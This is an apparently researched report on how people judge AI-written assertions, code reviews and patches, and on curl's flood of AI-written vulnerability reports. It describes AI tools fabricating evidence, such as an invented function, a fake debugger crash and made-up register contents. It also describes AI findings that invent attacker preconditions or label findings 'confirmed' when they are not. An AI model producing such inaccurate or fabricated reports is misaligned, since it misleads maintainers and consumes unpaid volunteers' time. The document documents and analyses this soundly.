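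AI explanations don't reliably speed up repairs either. Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, had 106 students fix six faulty C programs using the compiler's own error message, a message written by an expert, or an explanation by GPT-4. Students worked faster with GPT-4's explanations than with the compiler's messages in only one of the six tasks, and the experts' messages did better than both. Unlike scanner warnings, compiler errors need no triage, because the program won't build until someone fixes them.

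### Judging assertions written by an AI

Unlike these studies, an experiment from July 2026 shows how programmers respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong, with and without a written explanation, although it covers ordinary code rather than security. It tests assertions, lines of code that stop a program with an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers use them to check whether a function returned what it should. Some researchers hope that people can supervise AI-written software by reading short AI-written assertions instead of all the code, which only works if people notice when an assertion is wrong.

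For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. The study used 26 short functions, each with a description of what it should do and two assertions written by OpenAI models, one correct and one incorrect. Each participant judged ten assertions, assuming that the functions themselves worked.

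One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. These are its two assertions, with the variables renamed:

```
# Correct
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) \
       and result == sorted(set(result))

# Incorrect
assert result == sorted([x for x in a
                         if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The first assertion checks that every returned element occurs in both lists, and that the result is sorted and free of duplicates. Kaufman and Murali count an assertion as correct if it never rejects a right answer, even if it accepts some wrong ones. This one would accept an empty result even if the lists shared elements.

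The second assertion looks just as reasonable but rejects some correct results. Suppose list `a` is [1, 1, 2] and list `b` is [1, 4], so that the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion goes through `a` and keeps each element that occurs in `b` and appears exactly once in the result. Both 1s qualify, so the assertion expects [1, 1] and stops a program that works. The condition `result.count(x) == 1` doesn't exclude the duplicate, though it seems to, because it counts occurrences in the result, where 1 appears once, instead of in `a`, where it appears twice.

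Among participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the error, the widest gap of any function. The pattern reversed for another function, `match_parens`, where 82% caught the incorrect assertion and just 18% accepted the correct one, so people do not simply approve every assertion.

Across all the functions, participants accurately judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the AI's errors. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do better.

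Kaufman and Murali offer two explanations. People may be inclined to accept what an AI writes, or it may be harder to find a logical mistake than to confirm that there is none. The experiment had no comparison group with assertions written by people, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Sessions in which ten more programmers thought aloud lend some support to the second. In 31 of 50 cases, these programmers read the English description first and then went through the code to check that it matched. Many compared the two clause by clause, which works well if the AI has left out a requirement. It doesn't help with `common`, where the faulty assertion seems to cover every requirement and only an example with duplicates in the first list exposes the mistake. The programmers tried such counterexamples mostly when they already suspected an error.

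### Comments that leave out a condition

Most of the assertions came with an AI-written comment that described in English what the assertion checks. These comments are a weaker kind of justification than SAFE's explanations because they don't argue that the assertion is right. They are useful for research, though, because the experimenters could define a comment's quality exactly by comparing the cases it allows with the cases the assertion allows.

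| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Example for the correct assertion about `common` |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Allows the same cases | Elements are in both lists; the result is sorted and has no duplicates |
| Over-specified | Stricter | Adds that each element occurs only once in each list |
| Under-specified | Less strict | Leaves out the rule against duplicates |
| Incorrect | Stricter in some cases, less strict in others | Demands all the shared elements but leaves out sorting and duplicates |
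| None | | |

Before the experiment, Kaufman and Murali publicly registered their prediction that comments would help. On average, the comments made no significant difference to accuracy, even when they were exact. People with an exact comment took about 20 seconds longer per assertion than people without one (114.5 seconds against 94.3).

This result fits neither of the two rival accounts of what justifications do, because comments did not raise overall accuracy or affect judgments of correct and incorrect assertions differently. With only about 140 judgments for each type of comment, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

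The quality of the comment did matter. Participants who read under-specified comments had 0.58 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who read exact ones (p = .037). The under-specified group was also more confident than participants who had no comment, at 4.25 against 3.99 out of 5 (p = .005). Its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without a comment, but Kaufman and Murali present this difference only as an anecdotal observation. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for higher confidence is stronger than the evidence for lower accuracy.

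A comment can be accurate but incomplete, like a justification for line 42 of the online shop's code that never mentions the helper. The example in the table correctly describes two of the three things the assertion checks. A reader who relies on it has no reason to look for the third, and may feel that she has understood the line.

This complicates the request for shorter explanations that came up in all the SAFE studies. In response, the redesign used its one-sentence summary and moved the details behind a button, which only 6 of 16 participants pressed. Participants liked the result, but if a short summary omits a condition on which the warning depends, the reader may make a worse judgment and be more confident in it. Johnson and colleagues did not test for this.

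The comments came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Current models probably leave out conditions less often, though that wouldn't change how people react when a condition is missing. The functions were also much shorter than most code in a security audit. Kaufman and Murali expect longer programs to make the problem worse, but they have no data on this.

### The claim that even inaccurate explanations save time

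Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in favor of AI explanations in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, a study of scanner warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Language models judged whether each warning was real and gave reasons. The researchers state that these explanations cut the average time to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three, and that even inaccurate explanations help reviewers identify the issue faster.

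The paper offers almost no support for this. The ten-minute figure is an estimate from interviews with five Tencent employees, and Du and colleagues describe no experiment and give no timing data for the three-minute figure. They measured how often the models were right about 433 warnings, of which 328 were false alarms, and what the models cost to run. They don't report whether reviewers reached the right decision after reading the explanations, accurate or not.

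Those measurements raise concerns about inaccurate explanations. With a basic prompt, the four models recognized only 26% to 52% of the false alarms as false. They upheld the rest, roughly 160 to 240 warnings depending on the model, so a reviewer would have read reasons for fixing code that had nothing wrong with it. The best method combined the models with further static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but it also dismissed between 12% and 25% of the real bugs. To justify a dismissal, a model claims that the reported error can't occur, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) argues that a model's explanation alone can't establish this. For that reason, some newer tools filter warnings by proof. Du and colleagues accept that people must still review the results, but they suggest that the models could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual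 review.

Three minutes is believable as a review time. Participants in the SAFE experiment, who also had AI explanations, took a median of 3.5 minutes per warning but classified only about half of the warnings correctly. Most were far less experienced than Tencent's reviewers, so the comparison shows only that a quick decision made with an explanation can easily be wrong.

*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) also reports faster triage, but with similar gaps. Twelve professional developers took 29.1 seconds per alert with an AI-supported scanner and 42.3 seconds with an ordinary one, and their trust in the alerts rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. The AI also removed alerts it classified as false, so the developers may have had an easier set to work through. Gains in speed and trust also don't show that their decisions were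 right.

Reviewers can save time because an explanation leads them straight to the relevant code or because it persuades them to stop looking, so a study has to measure accuracy as well as speed. In Kaufman and Murali's study, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

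## Developers who start a code review from an AI-written review

The programmers who sorted scanner warnings only had to judge claims they were given. In code review, another developer reads a change before it joins a project's shared code and comments on anything that needs fixing, including problems nobody has pointed out. An AI-written review can therefore mislead even if every statement in it is true. In the online shop, it could correctly flag the database command on line 42, and a reviewer who spent her time confirming that might never notice that another file writes customers' passwords to a log.

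The main experiment on this question dates from 2024 and used GPT-4, but recent work such as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites it as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

### Three starting points for a review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience reviewed small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs, in a mix modeled on what ordinary code reviews find. About 70% were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs, so the experiment did not test security review.

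Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each from a different starting point:

- no AI review;
- a review by GPT-4;
- a complete review, which listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that an AI had produced it, to simulate a future tool that misses nothing.

Developers could delete, edit or add comments before submitting. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each starting point.

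| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the starting review (average) | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the submitted review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the submitted review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the starting review (average) | none | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4 |
| Total minutes (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
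| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but no more of the planted ones. In the study's statistical model, the odds of finding a planted issue were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review. But the study had so few reviews that the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about half the odds to twice the odds.

The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6, and the other issues people found unaided averaged 1.8. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the gap between 1.6 and 1.8 means little. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs, including one in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

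Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised on average, although the average counts in the table give about 81%. The researchers infer that reviewers considered the issues valid. They don't report whether the issues were valid, and they planted no false comments, so the experiment can't show how well reviewers reject an AI's mistaken findings. It also can't isolate the effect of the written reasons, because no group saw flagged lines without text.

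Developers on real projects seem less willing to accept AI-written review comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60–70% of such comments remained unresolved. But that figure reflects developers' decisions about whether to act on a comment, while reviewers in the experiment decided whether to pass one on.

Reviews took longer on average with either AI-written starting point, even the complete review, though chance could explain the differences. Tufano and colleagues think reviewers saved no time because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. So the reviewers who kept every comment in the complete review probably did read the comments before approving them.

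### Whether the AI's comments narrowed the search

Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers focused mostly on the places where the AI had commented. This may be because a comment gives the reviewer a line to open and a claim to check, while the rest of the code offers neither. Unlike the phishing analysts in Bono's trial, a reviewer who takes the absence of a comment as an all-clear has no justification to test. If she misses a problem as a result, she has made an omission error.

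The researchers' evidence suggests that starting from GPT-4's reviews leads developers to look in the same places. Across all 24 reviews without AI, developers commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 when they started from GPT-4's reviews. Individual reviews covered about as many lines either way, so the total was lower because reviewers of the same program commented on more of the same lines. If a team assigns two people to review a change, the second person adds less when both look in the same places. But some of the overlap is automatic, since people who keep the same eight comments from GPT-4 will have commented on the same lines wherever else they looked.

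The planted issues also suggest narrowing. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of them. If reviewers had found half of the remaining 58%, the same share they found when working alone, they would have reported about 71% of the planted issues, but they reported 50%. The 71% estimate assumes that the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the others. If GPT-4 had found only issues that people notice anyway, the total would have been 50% without any narrowing. That much overlap seems unlikely. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, though that study used different code.

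The results for the complete review suggest otherwise. Reviewers who started from it added about 5.6 issues to the four they were given. Those without AI reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted, leaving 5.7 others. By this rough count, reviewers given a perfect list reported about as many other issues as those given nothing. The narrowing is therefore plausible, but 24 reviews per group are too few to establish it.

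### Comments from colleagues and instructions to look for security flaws

Before AI reviews existed, *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) examined whether a colleague's comment distracts the next reviewer. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes, both of which contained two bugs of one type and a third bug of another type. Half the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs.

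In the first change, the comment was about a missing value passed into a function, which reviewers rarely check for. Of the developers who saw the comment, 62% found the second bug of that type, compared with 11% of those who didn't see it. In the second change, the comment was about an ordinary logical error, and seeing it made no significant difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments work as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs.

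The first conclusion is better supported than the second. In the first change, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't. That 16-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real loss. The experiment also used a single comment, which nobody would mistake for a complete review. A list of nine AI-written comments may make reviewers think someone has already searched the whole program, though neither study tested this explanation.

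What reviewers are looking for can greatly affect whether they find security flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants to review 160 lines of Java containing two such flaws. The code wrote a user's password and email address to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Without special instructions, 3% of reviewers found the first flaw and 21% found the second. When the researchers asked for a security review, the figures were 46% and 61%. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve these results, even when it contained only items relevant to the code.

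Many of the reviewers without instructions said they had been thinking about something else, such as structure or readability. An AI review full of comments about structure might encourage the same focus, while a single comment about a security flaw might remind the reviewer to look for others. Braz and colleagues planted only the two flaws, so their experiment doesn't show whether reviewers who focus on security miss more bugs of other kinds.

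### Reviewing first and reading the AI's review afterwards

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted her own. That way she searches without hints, and the AI can still add what she missed. This order saves no time, because she does a full manual review first. *Studying Quality Improvements* also suggests it, having found that about 40% of the issues raised only by ChatGPT, not by human reviewers, were meaningful. The reviewer would still have to separate those from the other 60%.

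No experiment has turned up that compares reading the AI review first with reading it after reviewing the code oneself. Tufano and colleagues did not test the second order, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on how and when AI help should appear.

The closest study, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), recorded the preferences of ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar who each reviewed two real code changes. For one change, an AI assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it answered only when the developer asked. The researchers chose the second arrangement partly because of Tufano and colleagues' findings.

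Most developers in the study preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One worried about being "colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The same developer suggested a compromise: the AI summarizes what the code does, the human looks for problems, and then the AI lists any others. This would give developers the context they valued without telling them where to look. The study didn't measure how many problems anyone found, so developers' preference for AI-first reviews isn't evidence that those reviews work better.

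Withholding comments also has drawbacks. Spadini and colleagues considered hiding human comments until everyone has submitted a review, as scientific journals often do, but warned that reviewers would duplicate work and learn less from one another. These problems seem smaller with an AI's review, because the reviewer can read it as soon as she finishes her own.

### Meta's trials of AI-written patches

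Meta has tested a different change to what reviewers see. Its tool MetaMateCR reads a human reviewer's comment and writes a patch, a code change meant to resolve the comment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomized trials that Meta ran in late 2024 to check that the patches didn't slow reviews down.

In the first trial, both the code's author and the reviewer saw the patches. Reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at each change than without the tool, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Engineers' feedback suggested that reviewers felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as the author's code before approving the change.

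In the second trial, Meta hid the patches from reviewers until they clicked to see them, but still showed them to authors. Viewing time was 1.2% higher than without the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .66). The p-value suggests a margin of error between 5 and 6 percentage points, so some of the delay may have remained. Authors accepted the patches about as often as before.

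The trials support the idea that reviewers spend their time on whatever they are shown. They don't show whether that time was useful, because Maddila and colleagues measured how long reviews took, not how many bugs got through. The extra checking may have caught bad patches. Meta's solution resembles Microsoft's decision to hide its phishing agent's all-clears. Both save time by sparing someone a check, although at Meta the author still sees the patch.

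### What reviewers say they need as evidence

Recent surveys ask reviewers what would convince them that AI-written code is safe to approve. This differs from relying on an AI-written review, and the answers are stated opinions rather than observed behavior. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written code.

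| What most often makes a reviewer confident enough to approve | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Her own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation from the person responsible, or the change's description | 15.9% | 8.8% |

Few respondents considered an explanation sufficient for either kind of code. Fewer did for AI-written code, but the difference was not statistically significant. The shift from tests to personal reasoning was statistically significant. Some respondents complained that AI-written tests and descriptions themselves need checking. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

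Experiments suggest that reviewers' behavior changes less than these answers imply. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, two with a note that the author had used AI. The author's seniority biased their reviews, but the note did not. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labeled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex.

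### Fewer missed issues from stronger models

GPT-4 is several generations old. Current models, including AI critics trained specifically to find bugs, would probably miss fewer of the planted issues. This could help a lot, since developers who started from the complete review included nearly every issue it listed in the review they submitted.

Narrowed search would reduce detection less if the AI missed fewer issues. If a reviewer keeps all the AI's correct comments, the share of issues that nobody reports is *m* × (1 − *r*), where *m* is the share the AI misses and *r* is the reviewer's chance of finding one of those herself. With GPT-4, *m* was 58% and about half the issues went unreported, so *r* was roughly 14%, compared with 50% for people working alone. If narrowed search explains that whole difference, it lowered detection by about 21 percentage points. With an AI that misses only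 10%, the same narrowing would lower detection by less than 4 points.

A better model misses fewer flaws, so less harm results when a reviewer focuses on the code it flags, but it doesn't make her search more widely. She might even search less if the model's good record leads her to expect that there is little left to find. The few remaining flaws can still be serious, and reviewers who all start from the same model's comments may all overlook the same ones. An attacker could also run that model and concentrate on the code it doesn't flag.

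## AI-written vulnerability reports sent to open-source projects

The volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software now receive AI-written vulnerability reports from strangers. They rarely know which model wrote a report, how often that model is wrong, or whether the sender checked the findings. A development team that uses AI reviews, by contrast, has chosen its tool and can learn how often it is right.

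The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with roughly 30 billion installations in phones, cars, servers and other devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures about the reports it receives, and the project makes the reports public. These field records include no comparison group of maintainers who received the same findings without the AI's text. They therefore show which errors the reports contained and what burden they created, but not whether people would have judged the findings more accurately without that text.

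### A crash that never happened

In May 2025, a user of HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025). The user claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by declaring that two streams of data depended on each other, which might let an attacker run code on the victim's computer.

The report looked like careful work. It included code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, advice on fixing the flaw, a rule for detecting the attack on a network, and a description of the crash as it would appear in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its internal state. Stenberg (2026) went through this evidence piece by piece in the slides for a talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*.

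| Evidence in the report | What it would mean if real | What Stenberg found |
|---|---|---|
| The function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` | The place where curl fails | No such function exists |
| A debugger session that ends in a crash | The attack works | The session is invented, and curl doesn't crash |
| A processor register full of the value 41 | The attacker's data has overwritten memory | The contents are invented |

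The invented details support one another. The server code sends long runs of the letter A, which is stored as 41 in hexadecimal, and the same 41s appear in the register, which would be good evidence in a real attack. The function's name starts with the name of a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a maintainer who failed to find the function in curl's own code might have searched the library next.

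There were small warning signs, although honest reports contain mistakes too. The debugger output appears under the heading "Expected Output", and a comment in the server code gives the number of streams as 100, but the loop opens 50.

A maintainer who runs the attack and sees no crash still has to consider whether she set it up wrongly. Searching for the function is quicker, but she would have to suspect first that it might not exist. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg said he had little experience of such reports at the time and wasted far too much time on this one.

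Questioning the sender didn't help much either. When Stenberg asked follow-up questions, he typically got an apology and another long AI-written text. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation describes similar trouble at other projects, saying that many people now sending reports lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' questions about them.

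### From fabricated reports to real bugs

In 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. In most years, more than 15% of the reports were real, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 were obvious AI fabrications, so most of the rejected reports had some other fault. He suspected that AI had misled many of those senders too, in ways that were harder to recognize. By February 2026 his estimate was 30 to 70%, though he warned that the exact rate was hard to assess.

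Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 working hours in total. If every report took that long, the team spent 9 to 72 hours per real vulnerability when one report in six was genuine, and 30 to 240 hours when one in twenty was. Some members had only about three hours a week to spend on curl.

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and left HackerOne. When it returned in March, still without a bounty, the reports had changed. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, that almost all involved AI, and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day.

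Better AI tools probably explain more of this change than the end of the bounty does. In early February, Stenberg saw little sign that removing the money had made a difference. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, and ending curl's bounty could hardly have affected those projects.

Fabricated reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, according to one of the autumn posts collected with Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. But in August, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, described banning a researcher whose AI had "grossly misled" him.

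The more common mistake now is to call an ordinary bug a vulnerability. About 43% of the reports curl received in 2026, up to November, described real bugs that the team judged to have no security significance. AI companies' own scans had the same weakness. In May, curl received a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first released only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding flaws. In November, curl received another batch of findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects.

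| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Real bugs only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report labeled all five of its findings "confirmed". The curl security team needed several hours to establish that three of them described behavior already mentioned in curl's documentation, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary*. One of the OSS Scanner findings had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

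Factual errors have declined since an earlier batch. In October 2025, the curl team finished working through 809 possible issues from two other AI tools, and about 15% were real problems of any kind, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. In the OSS Scanner batch, 41 of the 45 findings were real problems, or 91%. Tools may have different thresholds for reporting an issue, so these percentages don't measure the progress of any one model.

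OSS Scanner and curl also disagreed only slightly about most of the 36 ordinary bugs. OSS Scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings LOW, the mildest of curl's four severity levels, so its mistakes were mostly about where that level begins. Curl had also recently raised that threshold by deciding to reject more of the unlikely cases it would once have rated LOW.

### An accurate report with an invented precondition

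Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on the software's threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. A report can describe the code correctly and still go wrong by giving the attacker a power that the threat model rules out. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* lists several such reports that its author, a software maintainer, received. One of them concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The argument went like this:

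1. The website signs each cookie with a secret key, so that it can tell if a visitor has altered the contents.
2. When the cookie comes back, the server checks the signature and loads the contents with cPickle, a Python tool that can run instructions hidden in the data it loads.
3. An attacker who has the key can sign a cookie that contains hostile instructions.
4. The server accepts the signature and runs the instructions.

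Every step is correct, and a demonstration on a test server would work. But the attacker needs the key, and the report offered no way to get it. The design assumes the key stays secret. Anyone who steals it can already forge cookies, and on many sites could log in as another user. The security failure would be the theft of the key, which does not depend on cPickle.

A maintainer still can't dismiss the report at a glance. Running code on the server is worse than forging a login, so loading cookies more safely would limit the damage if the key leaked. According to the post, maintainers should fix a bug that makes another common bug much worse, though usually in public and without treating it as a vulnerability. To decide, the maintainer has to estimate how likely a leak is and how much worse cPickle would make it, neither of which can be determined from the code.

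Another report in the list included a proof of concept that called an internal function directly, bypassing the checks that normally surround it. Someone could do the same to the online shop by passing hostile text directly to the function that contains line 42. The screen would show other customers' orders, even though the helper would have stopped any real customer from sending that text.

According to the post, AI invents preconditions most often when someone asks it to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. This is one maintainer's impression, but it fits curl, where years of testing have removed most of the easy flaws and Stenberg complains about option combinations nobody would use in practice.

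### Why better reports take longer to judge

A maintainer can reject a fabricated report as soon as she finds that its main evidence is false. If the facts are right, she has to understand the code and decide whether anyone could realistically meet each condition of the attack. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October 2026, puts this work at hours to days per issue and notes that higher-quality reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick.

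In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) describes a dispute over a curl bug that continued for half a year after the bug was gone. He doesn't mention whether AI had a part in the report, but the case shows what the judgment involves. When curl connects to a website, it checks that the site's certificate covers the requested name. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `shop.example.com`. Because of the bug, curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot.

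The internet's naming system doesn't allow such a name. An attack would work only if the victim's own computer had an entry linking the name to an address where the attacker ran the server. Someone who can change that entry can probably already do worse things to the computer. The team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but decided it was not a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the numbering of known flaws. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with the team on 24 June 2026.

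A bug can still be serious when exploiting it depends on many unlikely conditions. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported that a malicious server could interrupt an upload and make curl run the attacker's code. The upload has to be about the right size, and the attacker has to know a lot about how the victim's system arranges its memory. Stenberg thinks most attempts would only crash curl, but the team rated the flaw HIGH, only the third with that rating since 2021. This attack requires control of a server that the victim uploads to, whereas the certificate attack mostly requires existing access to the victim's machine or local network.

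Curl's team confirmed the upload flaw within hours. The report included a complete test environment, which Stenberg called "awesome", for reproducing the problem. In this case, at least, a reviewer could judge a complicated claim quickly by running the test environment.

The text of the reports often slows reviewers down. According to Stenberg, AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, even when the issue is simple. The good ones start with a short paragraph in which a person explains the problem. That paragraph would have to include the preconditions. The cookie report, for example, would sound much more alarming if the summary left out the stolen key.

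The maintainers' verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described confirming a vulnerability and then deciding it was just a bug. The project also has reasons to be strict about what it calls a vulnerability, because each announcement makes security teams around the world install updates and adds work for curl's own team. MITRE's ruling is an outside check on one decision, but nobody has independently reviewed the rest, so the number of real flaws that tired maintainers have rejected is unknown.

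### Rules for people who send reports

Maintainers first tried rules about who or what had written a report, and these mostly failed. The curl project required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before senders stopped admitting that they had. Maintainers also banned users, who could then open new accounts.

Curl's current disclosure policy asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in "massive, AI-generated explanations". It also lists problems that the project doesn't normally consider vulnerabilities, such as those that arise only when a programmer uses curl in a way its documentation rules out. The policy applies a stricter standard to attacks by someone who already has access to the local system or network. Maintainers can cite a published threat model like this instead of arguing each case from scratch.

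*Fabricated conditions* recommends asking for a proof of concept that covers the whole attack under realistic circumstances, or an explanation of how each precondition could arise. This would catch both kinds of error, because the invented HTTP/3 crash would not occur and the cookie attack would have to begin with the theft of the key. A demonstration of only the last step establishes much less, because its author chose the conditions. Curl's policy doesn't require a proof of concept, but Stenberg says AI-assisted reports now often include good ones.

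The curl project runs about 200 automated checks on each proposed code change, and maintainers needn't look at the change until it passes. No comparable test can determine whether a reported bug matters for security.

The project has also tried to limit or spread the work. In July 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called this possibly its best decision in a long while. Since 26 October it has asked people to submit LOW- or MEDIUM-severity flaws publicly so that anyone can help assess them. It keeps more serious flaws private because attackers can also read public reports.

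### Checking reports before maintainers see them

Someone other than the maintainer can also check AI findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each real problem. The manual checks took about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and had released 14 of those fixes to users.

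The saving in reading time alone is large. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, if "thousands" means at least 2,000, reading all the raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours, while reading 99 reports would take about 50 to 100 hours.

The published results don't show how many of the discarded findings were duplicates, how many were false alarms and how many were real flaws that the researchers wrongly dismissed. Discarding a finding amounts to judging the flagged code safe, and maintainers never see the finding. The pilot also had no comparison group of projects that received the raw findings, so it is unclear how many of the 55 fixes depended on the filtering. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model along with the results and had an interest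 in a good outcome.

Anthropic's much larger effort led to fixes for a smaller share of its findings. The Next Web reported that the company scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos and that, by May 2026, 97 of its 1,726 validated findings had patches. Anthropic called the gap between finding and fixing flaws a major challenge. Later figures are hard to interpret. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger after five months and found that the published data covered only a small fraction of the findings and contained many discrepancies, though it considers AI tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

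About 6% of Anthropic's validated findings had patches by May, compared with 56% of the pilot's reports by mid-November. This difference doesn't measure how well filtering works, because the two efforts covered different projects, and the pilot's maintainers received suggested fixes and dealt with about 16 reports per project. A validated finding may also lack a patch just because nobody has had time to fix it.

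### Real flaws, and the volunteers who check them

Curl's record strongly supports the view that AI-written reports find flaws that people had missed. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the 87 it confirmed in nearly seven years of paying for reports. One company, Aisle, accounts for 35 published vulnerabilities over the past year or so, and Stenberg credits its skilled staff as well as its AI. Most of the new flaws are minor but still worth fixing, since attackers can run the same tools. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

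The evidence equally supports the complaint that the reports shift the work of checking to maintainers, many of them unpaid. At the 2025 rate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, one report a day takes 10 to 84 hours a week, and Stenberg now says that reports take longer. His slides cite an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

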